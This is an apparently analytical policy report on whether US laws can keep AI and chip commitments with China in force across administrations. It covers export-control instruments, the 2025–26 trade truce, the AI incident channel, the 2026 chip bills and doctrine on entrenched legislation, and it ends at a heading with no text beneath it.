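# Whether Laws Passed by Congress Can Keep AI and Chip Agreements with China in Force Across Changes of Government

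## Who can make and unmake an American promise to China on AI or chips

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and their governments bargain over it in two areas, trade and safety. The most capable AI systems run on processors designed by American companies, chiefly Nvidia, and the US government restricts which of these processors can be sold to Chinese buyers. On safety, the two governments have begun to discuss how to warn each other of serious AI accidents and whether humans must stay in charge of AI in military use.

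An American president can make promises to China on AI or chips quickly, usually without asking Congress, and the next president can drop them just as quickly. One possible remedy is a floor statute, a law that sets the least strict terms the executive may accept or apply. Whether such a law would survive a change of government (a new president, a new majority in Congress, or both) depends partly on the legal form of the promises around it. American law offers several forms, and some are much easier to undo than others.

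### Seven forms of commitment

The table runs from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Instrument | What it takes to make | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding arrangement (a political understanding that creates no legal duty) | The president or a cabinet member announces it | The president, by a word or by neglect |
| License policy | Commerce Department officials decide how to treat applications | The president, by instructing those officials |
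| Regulation | The Commerce Department publishes a rule | The department, by publishing another |
| Sole executive agreement (binding, on the president's authority alone) | The president or a delegate signs | Any later president, after whatever notice the agreement requires |
| Congressional-executive agreement | An ordinary law of both chambers authorizes or approves it | Presidents claim the power to withdraw; the law behind it stays until Congress repeals it |
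| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the Senate approve | Presidents claim the same power; any law that carries out the treaty stays |
| Statute | Both chambers pass it and the president signs, or two thirds of each override a veto | A later statute, by the same route |

In the first four rows, a president can reverse course without anyone's consent, but the difference between license policy and regulation still matters in practice. An export license is the Commerce Department's permission to ship a controlled item abroad. A regulation sets which items need a license and whether officials start from a presumption of denial or weigh each case on its merits. Under the case-by-case standard, officials can go from granting most applications to refusing most of them without changing any published text.

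An Article II treaty is the hardest of the seven to make but not the hardest to leave. Presidents have taken the United States out of treaties without a Senate vote, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether they need one. Any statute that Congress passed to carry out the agreement survives a withdrawal. An inspection duty in such a law would still bind American companies after the promise to the other country had ended. This is why the statute is at the bottom of the table, and why a proposal to keep an AI agreement in place by legislation involves more than having Congress vote on the agreement.

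### The source of the power over chip exports

The Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, but Congress has delegated much of it to the president. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, traces the president's authority over exports to statutes, including four comprehensive laws since 1949 on "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. The current one is the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed on 13 August 2018 as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law.

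The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act. It set out its legal authority in a rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Section 1753 of the Act authorizes the regulation of exports, of re-exports from one foreign country to another, and of transfers within a country. Section 1754 lets the executive list foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy, restrict shipments to them, and take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. These sections contain few numbers, and the Act mostly leaves the executive to decide how fast a chip can be before it needs a license and how many chips can be shipped.

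Section 1762(a) of the Export Control Reform Act matters just as much for how long a promise lasts. Federal agencies must ordinarily publish a proposed rule and take comments before they bind anyone, which takes months. The section exempts the Bureau from that step, so the Bureau can tighten or loosen controls within days.

Congress can take back authority it has delegated to the executive. Khawam cites as precedent the NDAA for fiscal 1999, in which Congress, worried about technology reaching China, reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved them from the Commerce Department's jurisdiction to the State Department's. Congress has so far chosen to leave the executive's freedom over chips alone, but the chip bills before it in late 2026 would narrow that freedom.

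### The trade truce

The oldest current understanding between the two governments is a trade truce that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, settled in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists its terms. China would suspend its newest export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need, and would buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans each year from 2026 to 2028. The United States would cut one set of tariffs, keep another on hold until 10 November 2026, and suspend for one year a Commerce regulation that exporters call the Affiliates Rule.

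The United States thus gave mostly one-year promises in exchange for some that ran to the end of Trump's term. Trump told reporters that the two countries would now renegotiate every year. The Diplomat found many of the commitments vague and noted that several informal deals between the two governments had already collapsed in 2025 because the governments disagreed about what the deals contained.

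The Affiliates Rule is an export control that became part of a trade bargain. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a license. In September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended those restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed organizations. Stakes held by different listed organizations are added together. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of a company that falls under the rule because two listed firms own 30 and 20 percent of it. The Bureau suspended the rule in November 2025, about six weeks after publishing it.

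Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that the truce would run for two more months, to 10 January 2027 (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). The Bureau then extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date, in a rule issued on 5 November that took effect on 9 November. *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) warned exporters that a suspension is not a repeal. The text of the Affiliates Rule remains on the books, and the Bureau can bring it back without further notice.

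Legally, the truce is a non-binding arrangement, and the American half of it on this point is one regulation that suspends another. That half is also a concession, which here means a promise to permit, supply or lift something rather than to keep a restriction in place.

China carries out its side of the truce in much the same way. Its Ministry of Commerce suspended export controls on 16 American entities for two months from 10 November, though exporters must still apply to the ministry for licenses, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). A second suspension, covering some dual-use goods, runs to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), which is 17 days after the truce ends. The ministry can end either suspension early or let it lapse.

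Courts can disrupt such a bargain too. The Supreme Court overturned Trump's emergency tariffs earlier in 2026, according to *China Suspends Additional US Tariffs for Two Months* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. Beijing has since said it may adjust its own measures if Washington replaces those tariffs with new duties under a different law.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

The commitments on AI safety are thinner. American and Chinese officials held a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing: diplomats and White House generalists ran the channel, and no agency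 with technical knowledge of AI models and authority over them had a stake in it. If this is right, a firmer legal form would have helped only if it had also made an agency responsible for the channel.

The present dialogue began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said afterwards that the two governments would hold formal talks on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). Washington had issued no matching statement when Asia Society's analysts wrote. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and concluded that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it.

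In New York in September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a system of alerts for AI incidents, and they did not discuss chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Xi then came to Washington, and the American record of that summit is again a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two sides agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next meeting by November. This time the Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms. Neither side made clear what would count as an incident or what each would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue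 amid AI tensions*.

Two months later, in mid-November, VOA (2026), relaying a Reuters report, said the channel was not yet operational and that communication still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism, whose scope and operation remained unclear. That is weaker than the September wording, in which the leaders agreed to establish one.

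A second understanding from Shenzhen concerns human control of AI, and the American and Chinese accounts of it differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the Xinhua version quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This wording is broader because it doesn't mention the military, and softer because it reports a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement between the presidents. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would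 monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The dialogue, the channel and the human-control understanding all belong in the top row of the table. A future president could abandon any of them without needing a law repealed or sending a withdrawal notice. No firmer instrument is in sight. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

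### Chip policy from April 2025 to November 2026

Chip exports differ from the AI talks in that real law governs them. The law has moved a great deal all the same.

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just below the speed at which American rules required a license for China. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would ban H20 sales to China. In July it reversed itself and allowed them. Beijing responded by telling Chinese companies not to buy the chip. In December 2025 the administration said it would also permit sales of two much more powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, with a 25 percent tariff going to the US Treasury. David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to be pushed into building its own. Khawam, who recounts these decisions, sees them as a break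 with the long-standing American position that national security controls are not negotiable.

In January 2026 the Bureau turned the December decision into a regulation, which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and the MI325X. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers screen their own clients to keep the chips from the Chinese military. The rule also capped total shipments of each chip at 50 percent of its sales in the United States. According to Khawam, even this cap would let China acquire nearly 900,000 chips as powerful as the H200, roughly double the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026. The Bureau chose the 50 percent figure itself, and nothing in the Export Control Reform Act would stop it from changing the figure to 80 or 10.

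The next large step tightened controls. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Bureau released a rule on overseas data centers. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been able to rent time on them in third countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country. TPP, the measure of chip speed in American export rules, is operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 TPP per chip. The January cap would have allowed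 far more chips, 900,000, into China itself.

The rule also covers data centers that already have the chips. If one later starts to provide that much computing power to a restricted customer, its owner or operator must obtain authorization, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too, unless the recipient is headquartered in America and files reports. The rule was due to take effect on publication, which the Bureau had scheduled for 19 November. Officials will judge applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so much of the rule's severity will depend on license policy, which is one row higher in the table. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200 was still the best chip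 China could buy under license, and that few Chinese orders had come in.

The November 2026 rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. The Biden administration had published that rule in January 2025, in its last weeks. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, but left it on the books for another eighteen months. When people worry about a change of government, they usually have in mind reversals like this one and the end of the Geneva channel.

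The Trump administration tightened controls three times and loosened them three times between April 2025 and November 2026, counting the Affiliates Rule and treating the H200 decision and the January regulation as a single step. No presidential election took place between any of these steps. The causes were a trade negotiation, a new theory of how to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, and possibly a scandal. *BIS's 50% Rule* links the November rule to allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, had diverted chips to China. The scandal may have affected only the timing, since exporters had expected such a rule for some time.

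Disagreement inside the administration also played a part. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, as the department noted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent had publicly differed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. When CNBC asked him about it, he answered that everyone was committed to following the president's instructions. Under the present statute, the power does lie with the president. Trump made the same point more personally when he told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

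A floor statute that Congress designed only to constrain the next president would therefore leave much of the problem unaddressed. The president in office when it passes is likely to test it first, while trying to extend a truce or prepare for a summit, and the same officials will still be deciding who gets a license.

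## What the 2026 chip-control bills fix, and for how long

Three bills before Congress in late 2026 would write into statute some of the chip rules that the Commerce Department now sets on its own. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the fastest AI chips to China and attach conditions to sales of slower ones. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track their chips' location, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to put all three into the final defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027, which was the last consent they needed before the floor votes. Negotiators had not yet released the text.

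Earlier versions of the bills are still a fair guide to their contents, since people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had changed very little. AI OVERWATCH comes closest of the three to a floor statute, but lawmakers cut the duration of its central ban by more than half as the bill moved through Congress.

### The two tiers of AI OVERWATCH

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the House version, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), on 30 April. Both bills sort AI chips into two tiers.

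The lower tier consists of "covered integrated circuits". A data-center chip is covered if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. A slower chip can also be covered if it is fast for its size, which the bill measures by performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres), or if it moves data to and from memory at 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. Khawam thinks Nvidia's H20 is not covered under the speed tests but may be covered under the memory test.

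The definition also covers any data-center chip that the Commerce Department lists in its AI-chip categories. The department can therefore extend the bill's duties to more chips by adding them to its list, but removing a chip doesn't exempt it if it meets the bill's numerical tests. The bill fixes the formula for TPP as it stood on 1 January 2026, so that officials can't change a chip's score by redefining the measure.

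The Commerce Department may still license a covered chip for a Chinese buyer, but only after a good deal of paperwork. Under the April bill it must send the application and the proposed license to two congressional committees at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days if it submits them between 10 July and 7 September. It must also certify four things:

- The sale has enforceable safeguards, and the buyer has not supported and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations.
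- The sale will not harm the American defense industry or leave American buyers short of chips.
- The sale will not erode the American lead in installed computing power.
- The sale will not harm national security.

The same rules cover Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and any company anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. The department may not issue a single license for a whole class of sales.

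The House and Senate texts differ over what Congress can do during the 30 days. Khawam describes a procedure in the House text for a joint resolution of disapproval, which both chambers would have to pass and the president could veto. The April Senate bill keeps the wait and the certifications but has no such procedure.

The Commerce Department must deny every application for chips in the upper tier, "restricted integrated circuits", and neither text has a waiver or an emergency exception. A chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is 21 or more. A chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 is restricted at a much lower TPP, because it only has to meet the lower tier's thresholds for TPP and performance density.

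### Where an H200 and a Blackwell chip fall

Nvidia's published specifications put the H200 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying the trillions by the bit length gives its TPP:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, manages about 4,500 trillion:

4,500 × 8 = 36,000

The scores are the same with 16-bit operations, because each chip performs half as many of them per second. The H200's score is also consistent with the figure of about 16,000 TPP per chip that underlies the November data-center rule.

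The H200 is between 4,800 and 21,000 and was on sale before 2026, so the department could license it after making the certifications and waiting. The B200 is far above 21,000, so the department would have to refuse a license.

Suppose Nvidia releases a chip in 2027 that is a third as fast as the H200. Its TPP would be about 5,280, well under the upper threshold. But because the chip is new and its TPP is over 4,800, the department would have to refuse a license for it too, even though a Chinese company could buy the faster H200 under license. The drafters intended this result. Khawam explains the date rule as a response to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below an earlier threshold.

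The date rule will also tighten the ban without any further vote, an effect that may matter more over time. Among chips that meet the speed or density tests, only those already on the market at the start of 2026 can be licensed, and fewer of these will be available as manufacturers stop making them.

### The strategy and the threshold lock

Both texts would begin by canceling every existing license for covered chips. The department would then have to refuse new applications until 14 days after the administration gives Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a government-wide plan for staying ahead of China. The April bill sets no deadline for this strategy, but an administration that wants to allow H200 sales would have good reason to write it quickly.

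For 24 months after the strategy is delivered, the department may not change the bill's technical thresholds for either tier. After that, it may change them if it finds that the change would not harm national security, consults the two committees 30 days ahead, updates the strategy, and wins a majority on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, an interagency body that deals with export licensing. A proposed amendment to the House's defense bill, which Mast filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026, contains the same 24-month restriction.

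Once the lock ended, a president who wanted to sell B200s to China could have the upper thresholds raised past the B200's scores if his own appointees on the interagency committee agreed. Congress would get a month's notice but would not have to vote. The ban in these two texts has no end date, but after two years the executive regains much of its control over what the ban covers.

Even so, the thresholds would probably still be locked when the next president takes office in January 2029. This would happen if the administration delivered its strategy at any time after 20 January 2027.

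### From no end date to 18 months

The text senators put forward in July for their defense bill was weaker. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips. According to *Tech* (2026), a news item that Banks's office reposted, the bill's managers had shortened the ban from two years. The April bill contains no two-year ban, so the item may refer to a later draft or to the 24-month lock on thresholds. In Eastland's account of the December deal, the ban lasts "at least 18 months".

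The certifications for slower chips seem to have changed as well. Banks's summary lists findings that exports will not undermine American supply, divert the world's chip-making capacity, breach existing controls on users and uses, or give unauthorized parties remote access. It does not list the April bill's findings on national security and the American lead in computing power. If the final text leaves those out, an official who wants to approve a sale will be able to do so more easily, because the remaining findings are narrower.

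The dates below assume that Trump signs the defense bill in late December 2026 and that the 18 months run from his signature.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce with China expires |
| December 2027 | Congress passes the fiscal 2028 defense bill, if it keeps to a December schedule |
| Late June 2028 | The 18-month ban ends |
| 7 November 2028 | Presidential election |
| Late December 2028 | A two-year ban would have ended |
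| 20 January 2029 | The next president takes office |

The ban would end almost seven months before the next inauguration, so unless Congress renewed it, it would bind only the president who signs it. A two-year ban would also end before the inauguration, by about four weeks. A ban starting in late December 2026 would have to last nearly 25 months to bind the next president at all.

A Reuters explainer in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, suggested that AI OVERWATCH could make it harder for future administrations to loosen restrictions. That was true of the January and April texts. With an 18-month ban, whether the bill has that effect depends on what remains in force after June 2028.

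Whether the certification requirement expires with the ban could matter more to the next president than the ban itself. The April bill defines a restricted chip as a kind of covered chip. If the final text keeps that definition and puts an end date only on the ban, a B200 would drop into the lower tier when the ban lapsed, and the department would still have to make certifications before licensing it. If the whole section lapsed, the B200 would return to the department's ordinary discretion under the Export Control Reform Act. Banks's summary attaches the 18 months to the ban alone, which suggests that the certification requirement would remain.

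### What a sunset does to the votes

A sunset is a date on which a provision lapses unless Congress renews it. Opponents of a permanent ban must get a repeal through the House, find 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and persuade the president to sign it. If the ban has a sunset, they can wait for it to lapse, and the ban's supporters must get a renewal through the same stages.

In the Senate, 41 supporters of the ban can block its repeal if it is permanent, but 41 opponents can block its renewal if it expires.

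The president's position also improves, because he can veto a renewal and 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto. In 2027 and 2028 that president will be Trump, whom the ban constrains.

Senators can also block a renewal for reasons unrelated to chips. On 14 July 2026, a motion to begin Senate debate on the defense bill failed despite a vote of 50 to 46 in favor. The chip measures were planned for inclusion in that bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* cites Democrats' objections to military action involving Iran and to the level of defense spending.

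Supporters of the ban could try to renew it in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, as Eastland points out, and a renewal inside it would be hard to veto. But the fiscal 2028 bill, if it passes in December 2027, is the last regular one before the ban ends, and the next would come about six months afterward. Congress could then enact the ban again, but the department might already have licensed sales by then, and a new law can't bring back chips that have reached China.

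There are still reasonable arguments for a sunset. Khawam objects to the mandatory ban in the House text because it reflects one assessment of the threat at one political moment, and legislative inertia could keep it in force after the reasons for it are gone. Chip thresholds become outdated especially quickly. An end date forces Congress to revisit the issue, and it may also have won over lawmakers who would not have voted for a permanent ban. But it also means this part of the law no longer serves the purpose of a floor statute, which is to stay in force when the government changes.

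### Chip Security, MATCH and remote access

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard. In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Rocco presents the measure as a way to detect smuggling into China. Rocco was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that endorsed all three bills.

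The Act would require chips to be tracked but leave most of the technical details, including how strict the tracking is, to the Commerce Department. A version filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would require the Commerce Secretary to assess the available mechanisms, consult industry, and report to Congress within 210 days on those the department plans to propose. If the bill became law in late December, the report would be due in July 2027. One administration might ask for a mechanism built into the chip that confirms its location, and the next might accept software that counts the chips in a data center.

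Nvidia has already moved toward the second of these. On 30 November it announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. If the department accepted such software as sufficient, the law would add little to what Nvidia, the largest seller, already does for these customers, except that the company could no longer drop the requirement.

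The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment, especially machines made by the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. As Eastland describes it, American officials would first negotiate with allied governments for a set period. If the talks failed, the bill would require the administration to impose American controls on the foreign companies' sales to China. Setting this consequence in advance makes the threat to the allies more credible and prevents the administration from letting the matter drop.

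Earlier drafts of MATCH would have barred companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already own. Chipmaking tools need regular maintenance, so this could have reduced China's existing output as well as its future purchases. The December text weakened this important provision by letting the companies service the machines with permission from Washington. Servicing would therefore depend on license policy, which a president can change at will. Eastland mentions neither a waiver nor an end date for MATCH or the Chip Security Act.

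The House passed the Remote Access Security Act separately, and Eastland does not list it among the measures going into the defense bill. The Act would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to controlled chips when their use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The November 2026 rule regulates rented computing power indirectly, through the chips in the data center, whereas the Act would let the department regulate the rental itself. But the Act would not require the department to use this power.

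According to Eastland, the final AI OVERWATCH text in the defense bill includes provisions, backed by Republican Senator Dave McCormick, meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centers. How much these provisions add to the November rule depends on whether they forbid such access or leave the decision to the department.

### Why these bills got further than GAIN AI

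Congress had come close to legislating on chip exports a year earlier. On 9 October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass its defense bill for fiscal 2026, which included the GAIN AI Act (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). The measure, from Banks and Warren, would have given American customers priority by requiring chipmakers to submit a "Certification of Priority for United States Customers" (quoted in Mondaq) when they sought a license to export advanced chips.

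The White House and Nvidia lobbied against GAIN AI, and negotiators dropped it from the final bill. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Banks's office says the core principles of GAIN AI survived in the January 2026 rule on the H200, but the Commerce Department can rewrite that rule at any time.

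The 2026 bills also met resistance. In August, three conservative groups wrote to House leaders in support of them, and Semafor reported that the White House opposed them. The House defense bill passed on 22 July had no comparable provisions. The bills still survived the December negotiations, the stage where GAIN AI had failed and where the White House and the agencies usually press for final changes.

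Nvidia had less to lose by then, because it had told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling the H200 there, although it still took in $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the three months to October. At the end of November it signaled that it was open to supporting some limits on exports to American adversaries. Its standing in Washington had also fallen, and The Standard reported calls from both parties for tighter curbs on China's access to advanced chips.

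The content of the bills probably mattered at least as much. GAIN AI would have put a new condition on sales that the administration wanted to allow. The 18-month ban forbids sales that Trump says he opposes, and it ends before he leaves office. He has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, and Banks presents AI OVERWATCH as a law that "codifies" the president's own restrictions. This makes the ban much easier for the White House to accept, but it also means the ban will change little unless Trump changes his mind.

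### The case against the bills, and the sponsors' reply

David Sacks, who had defended the H200 decision for the White House, objected on constitutional and political grounds. He shared a January social media post that described AI OVERWATCH as an assault on presidential authority, with the comment "Correct." Khawam answers that this authority comes from statute and that Congress has prohibited particular exports before.

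The commercial objection is stronger. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman discusses his 1998 vote to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. He now thinks the vote did harm, because foreign manufacturers developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American controls. He expects the chip bills to push customers away in the same way. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year before. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, calls the tracking mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

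The satellite comparison fits some of the bills better than others. The 1998 law made American satellites harder to sell to customers in friendly countries, and those customers went elsewhere. The Chip Security Act, which puts a requirement on advanced chip exports in general, could have a similar effect, and so could MATCH, which puts pressure on allied suppliers. AI OVERWATCH, by contrast, restricts sales to a handful of adversaries. The April bill also loosens the rules for other destinations by letting approved American companies ship chips to most other countries without a license if they keep control of the chips, keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, and pass annual checks.

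Huawei's growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because during the same months Washington was willing to license the H200 and Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying American chips. Huawei might have grown just as much if American policy had been looser.

Supporters of the bills have their own argument about quantity. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former American AI policy official, that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times as powerful in 2027. It adds that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029. FDD Action lobbies for the bill, and three million is more than three times the 900,000 that Khawam estimates the January rule would allow. But if China's main shortage is computing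 power, even 900,000 would relieve a good part of it. Mast made the point more bluntly, accusing Nvidia of fighting to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent".

The bills would also prevent the president, while the ban lasted, from offering Beijing Blackwell chips in return for rare earths, an extension of the truce or cooperation on AI safety. Khawam would prefer to put even the fastest chips under congressional review, so that the executive could propose a sale and quietly withdraw it if Congress objected. He concedes that this works only with an administration that accepts Congress's role, and that the bills' drafters probably assumed they did not have such an administration.

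The sponsors want the law to keep these chips out of negotiations with China. A president who cannot approve their sale cannot be persuaded to do so at a summit, and he can truthfully say that the decision is not his. But an 18-month ban would last only until the middle of 2028. Trump could then license Blackwell chips again until January 2029, subject to any certifications the final text still requires, and nothing in the published versions would stop him from promising Xi in 2027 that he will.

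## Repeal by a later Congress

A later Congress could repeal the Blackwell ban even if its end date were removed, and no wording in the original law can prevent that. A statute's protection comes from the number of votes needed to repeal it. The Constitution and the Senate's rules set that number, but each election changes who can cast those votes.

### The rule against binding later legislatures

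American courts took the rule from English law. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court cited the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone for the principle that one legislature cannot bind its successors. The Court had applied the rule in an 1879 case from Ohio, *Newton v. Commissioners*. The state legislature had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County, and a later legislature moved the seat to Youngstown. The Court allowed the move, reasoning that each legislature has the same power over public matters as the one before it.

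When two statutes conflict and no reading can reconcile them, the later one wins. The Supreme Court applied the same principle to treaties with China in *Chae Chan Ping v. United States* (1889). A Chinese laborer had left California with a certificate entitling him to return, and the treaties protected people in his position. While he was abroad, Congress canceled the certificates. The Court held that the later law overrode the treaties.

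Posner and Vermeule (2002) argued in *Legislative Entrenchment* that courts and scholars should abandon the rule against entrenched laws. They call a law entrenched if it binds later legislatures that act in the same form. Their example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority may repeal the ban. A later simple majority could first repeal the two-thirds requirement and then the ban, unless the law also required a two-thirds majority to repeal the requirement itself.

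Posner and Vermeule argue for allowing laws that later majorities can't easily repeal, first because such laws make a government's promises more credible. A government that can't easily break its promises can borrow more cheaply, for instance, because lenders have less to fear from the next government. Posner and Vermeule add that Congress could signal resolve to foreign rivals by passing a large military budget that only a two-thirds vote could cut, and that later majorities might prefer this to the other available signal, stationing troops abroad. A floor statute for chips would have a similar purpose.

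They also find nothing in the Constitution that bars one Congress from binding later ones. Article I gives legislative power to Congress but doesn't divide that power between one Congress and the next. If every Congress may bind its successors, all of them have the same formal authority. Nobody objects to sunset clauses, although they also shape what a later Congress inherits.

The best-known objections to entrenchment are democratic. The legal scholar Michael Klarman holds that present majorities should rule themselves, and Julian Eule argued that the Constitution's election schedule limits each Congress's mandate. Posner and Vermeule answer that such arguments would count against constitutions too, which also prevent today's majority from doing as it likes. *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky 2003) replies directly to them, and other defenders of the rule against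 entrenchment argued that the Constitution's original meaning forbids it.

The defenders of the rule against entrenchment have the stronger argument. The Constitution sets out how a bill becomes law and how the people may put something beyond the reach of ordinary law, which normally takes two thirds of each chamber and three quarters of the states. If entrenchment were valid, 51 senators could give a chip threshold much of the same protection. The comparison with sunset clauses is also weaker than it looks, because a later Congress can re-enact an expired law by ordinary legislation but could not repeal an entrenched one that way.

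Even if Posner and Vermeule are right that Congress may entrench a law against repeal, that would give a Chinese negotiator little assurance. They take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched law against a later one. If courts did not, the promise would depend on the later Congress choosing to respect it.

Congress can at least try to make repeal conspicuous. Under the National Emergencies Act, a later law overrides the Act only if it refers to the Act and declares that it overrides it. Posner and Vermeule call this partial entrenchment, because a simple majority can still repeal the Act but has to do it openly.

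The Supreme Court has since given such clauses less weight. *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) concerned an old statute under which a repeal leaves earlier criminal penalties in place unless the new law expressly says otherwise. The Court held that Congress can override this requirement by implication, and it applied the lighter drug sentences of a 2010 law to people who committed their crimes before the law passed but were sentenced afterwards.

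A clause of this kind would still be worth adding to a floor statute, because it would give officials and judges a reason not to read a vague line in a later trade law as permission to sell Blackwell chips.

### The votes a repeal needs

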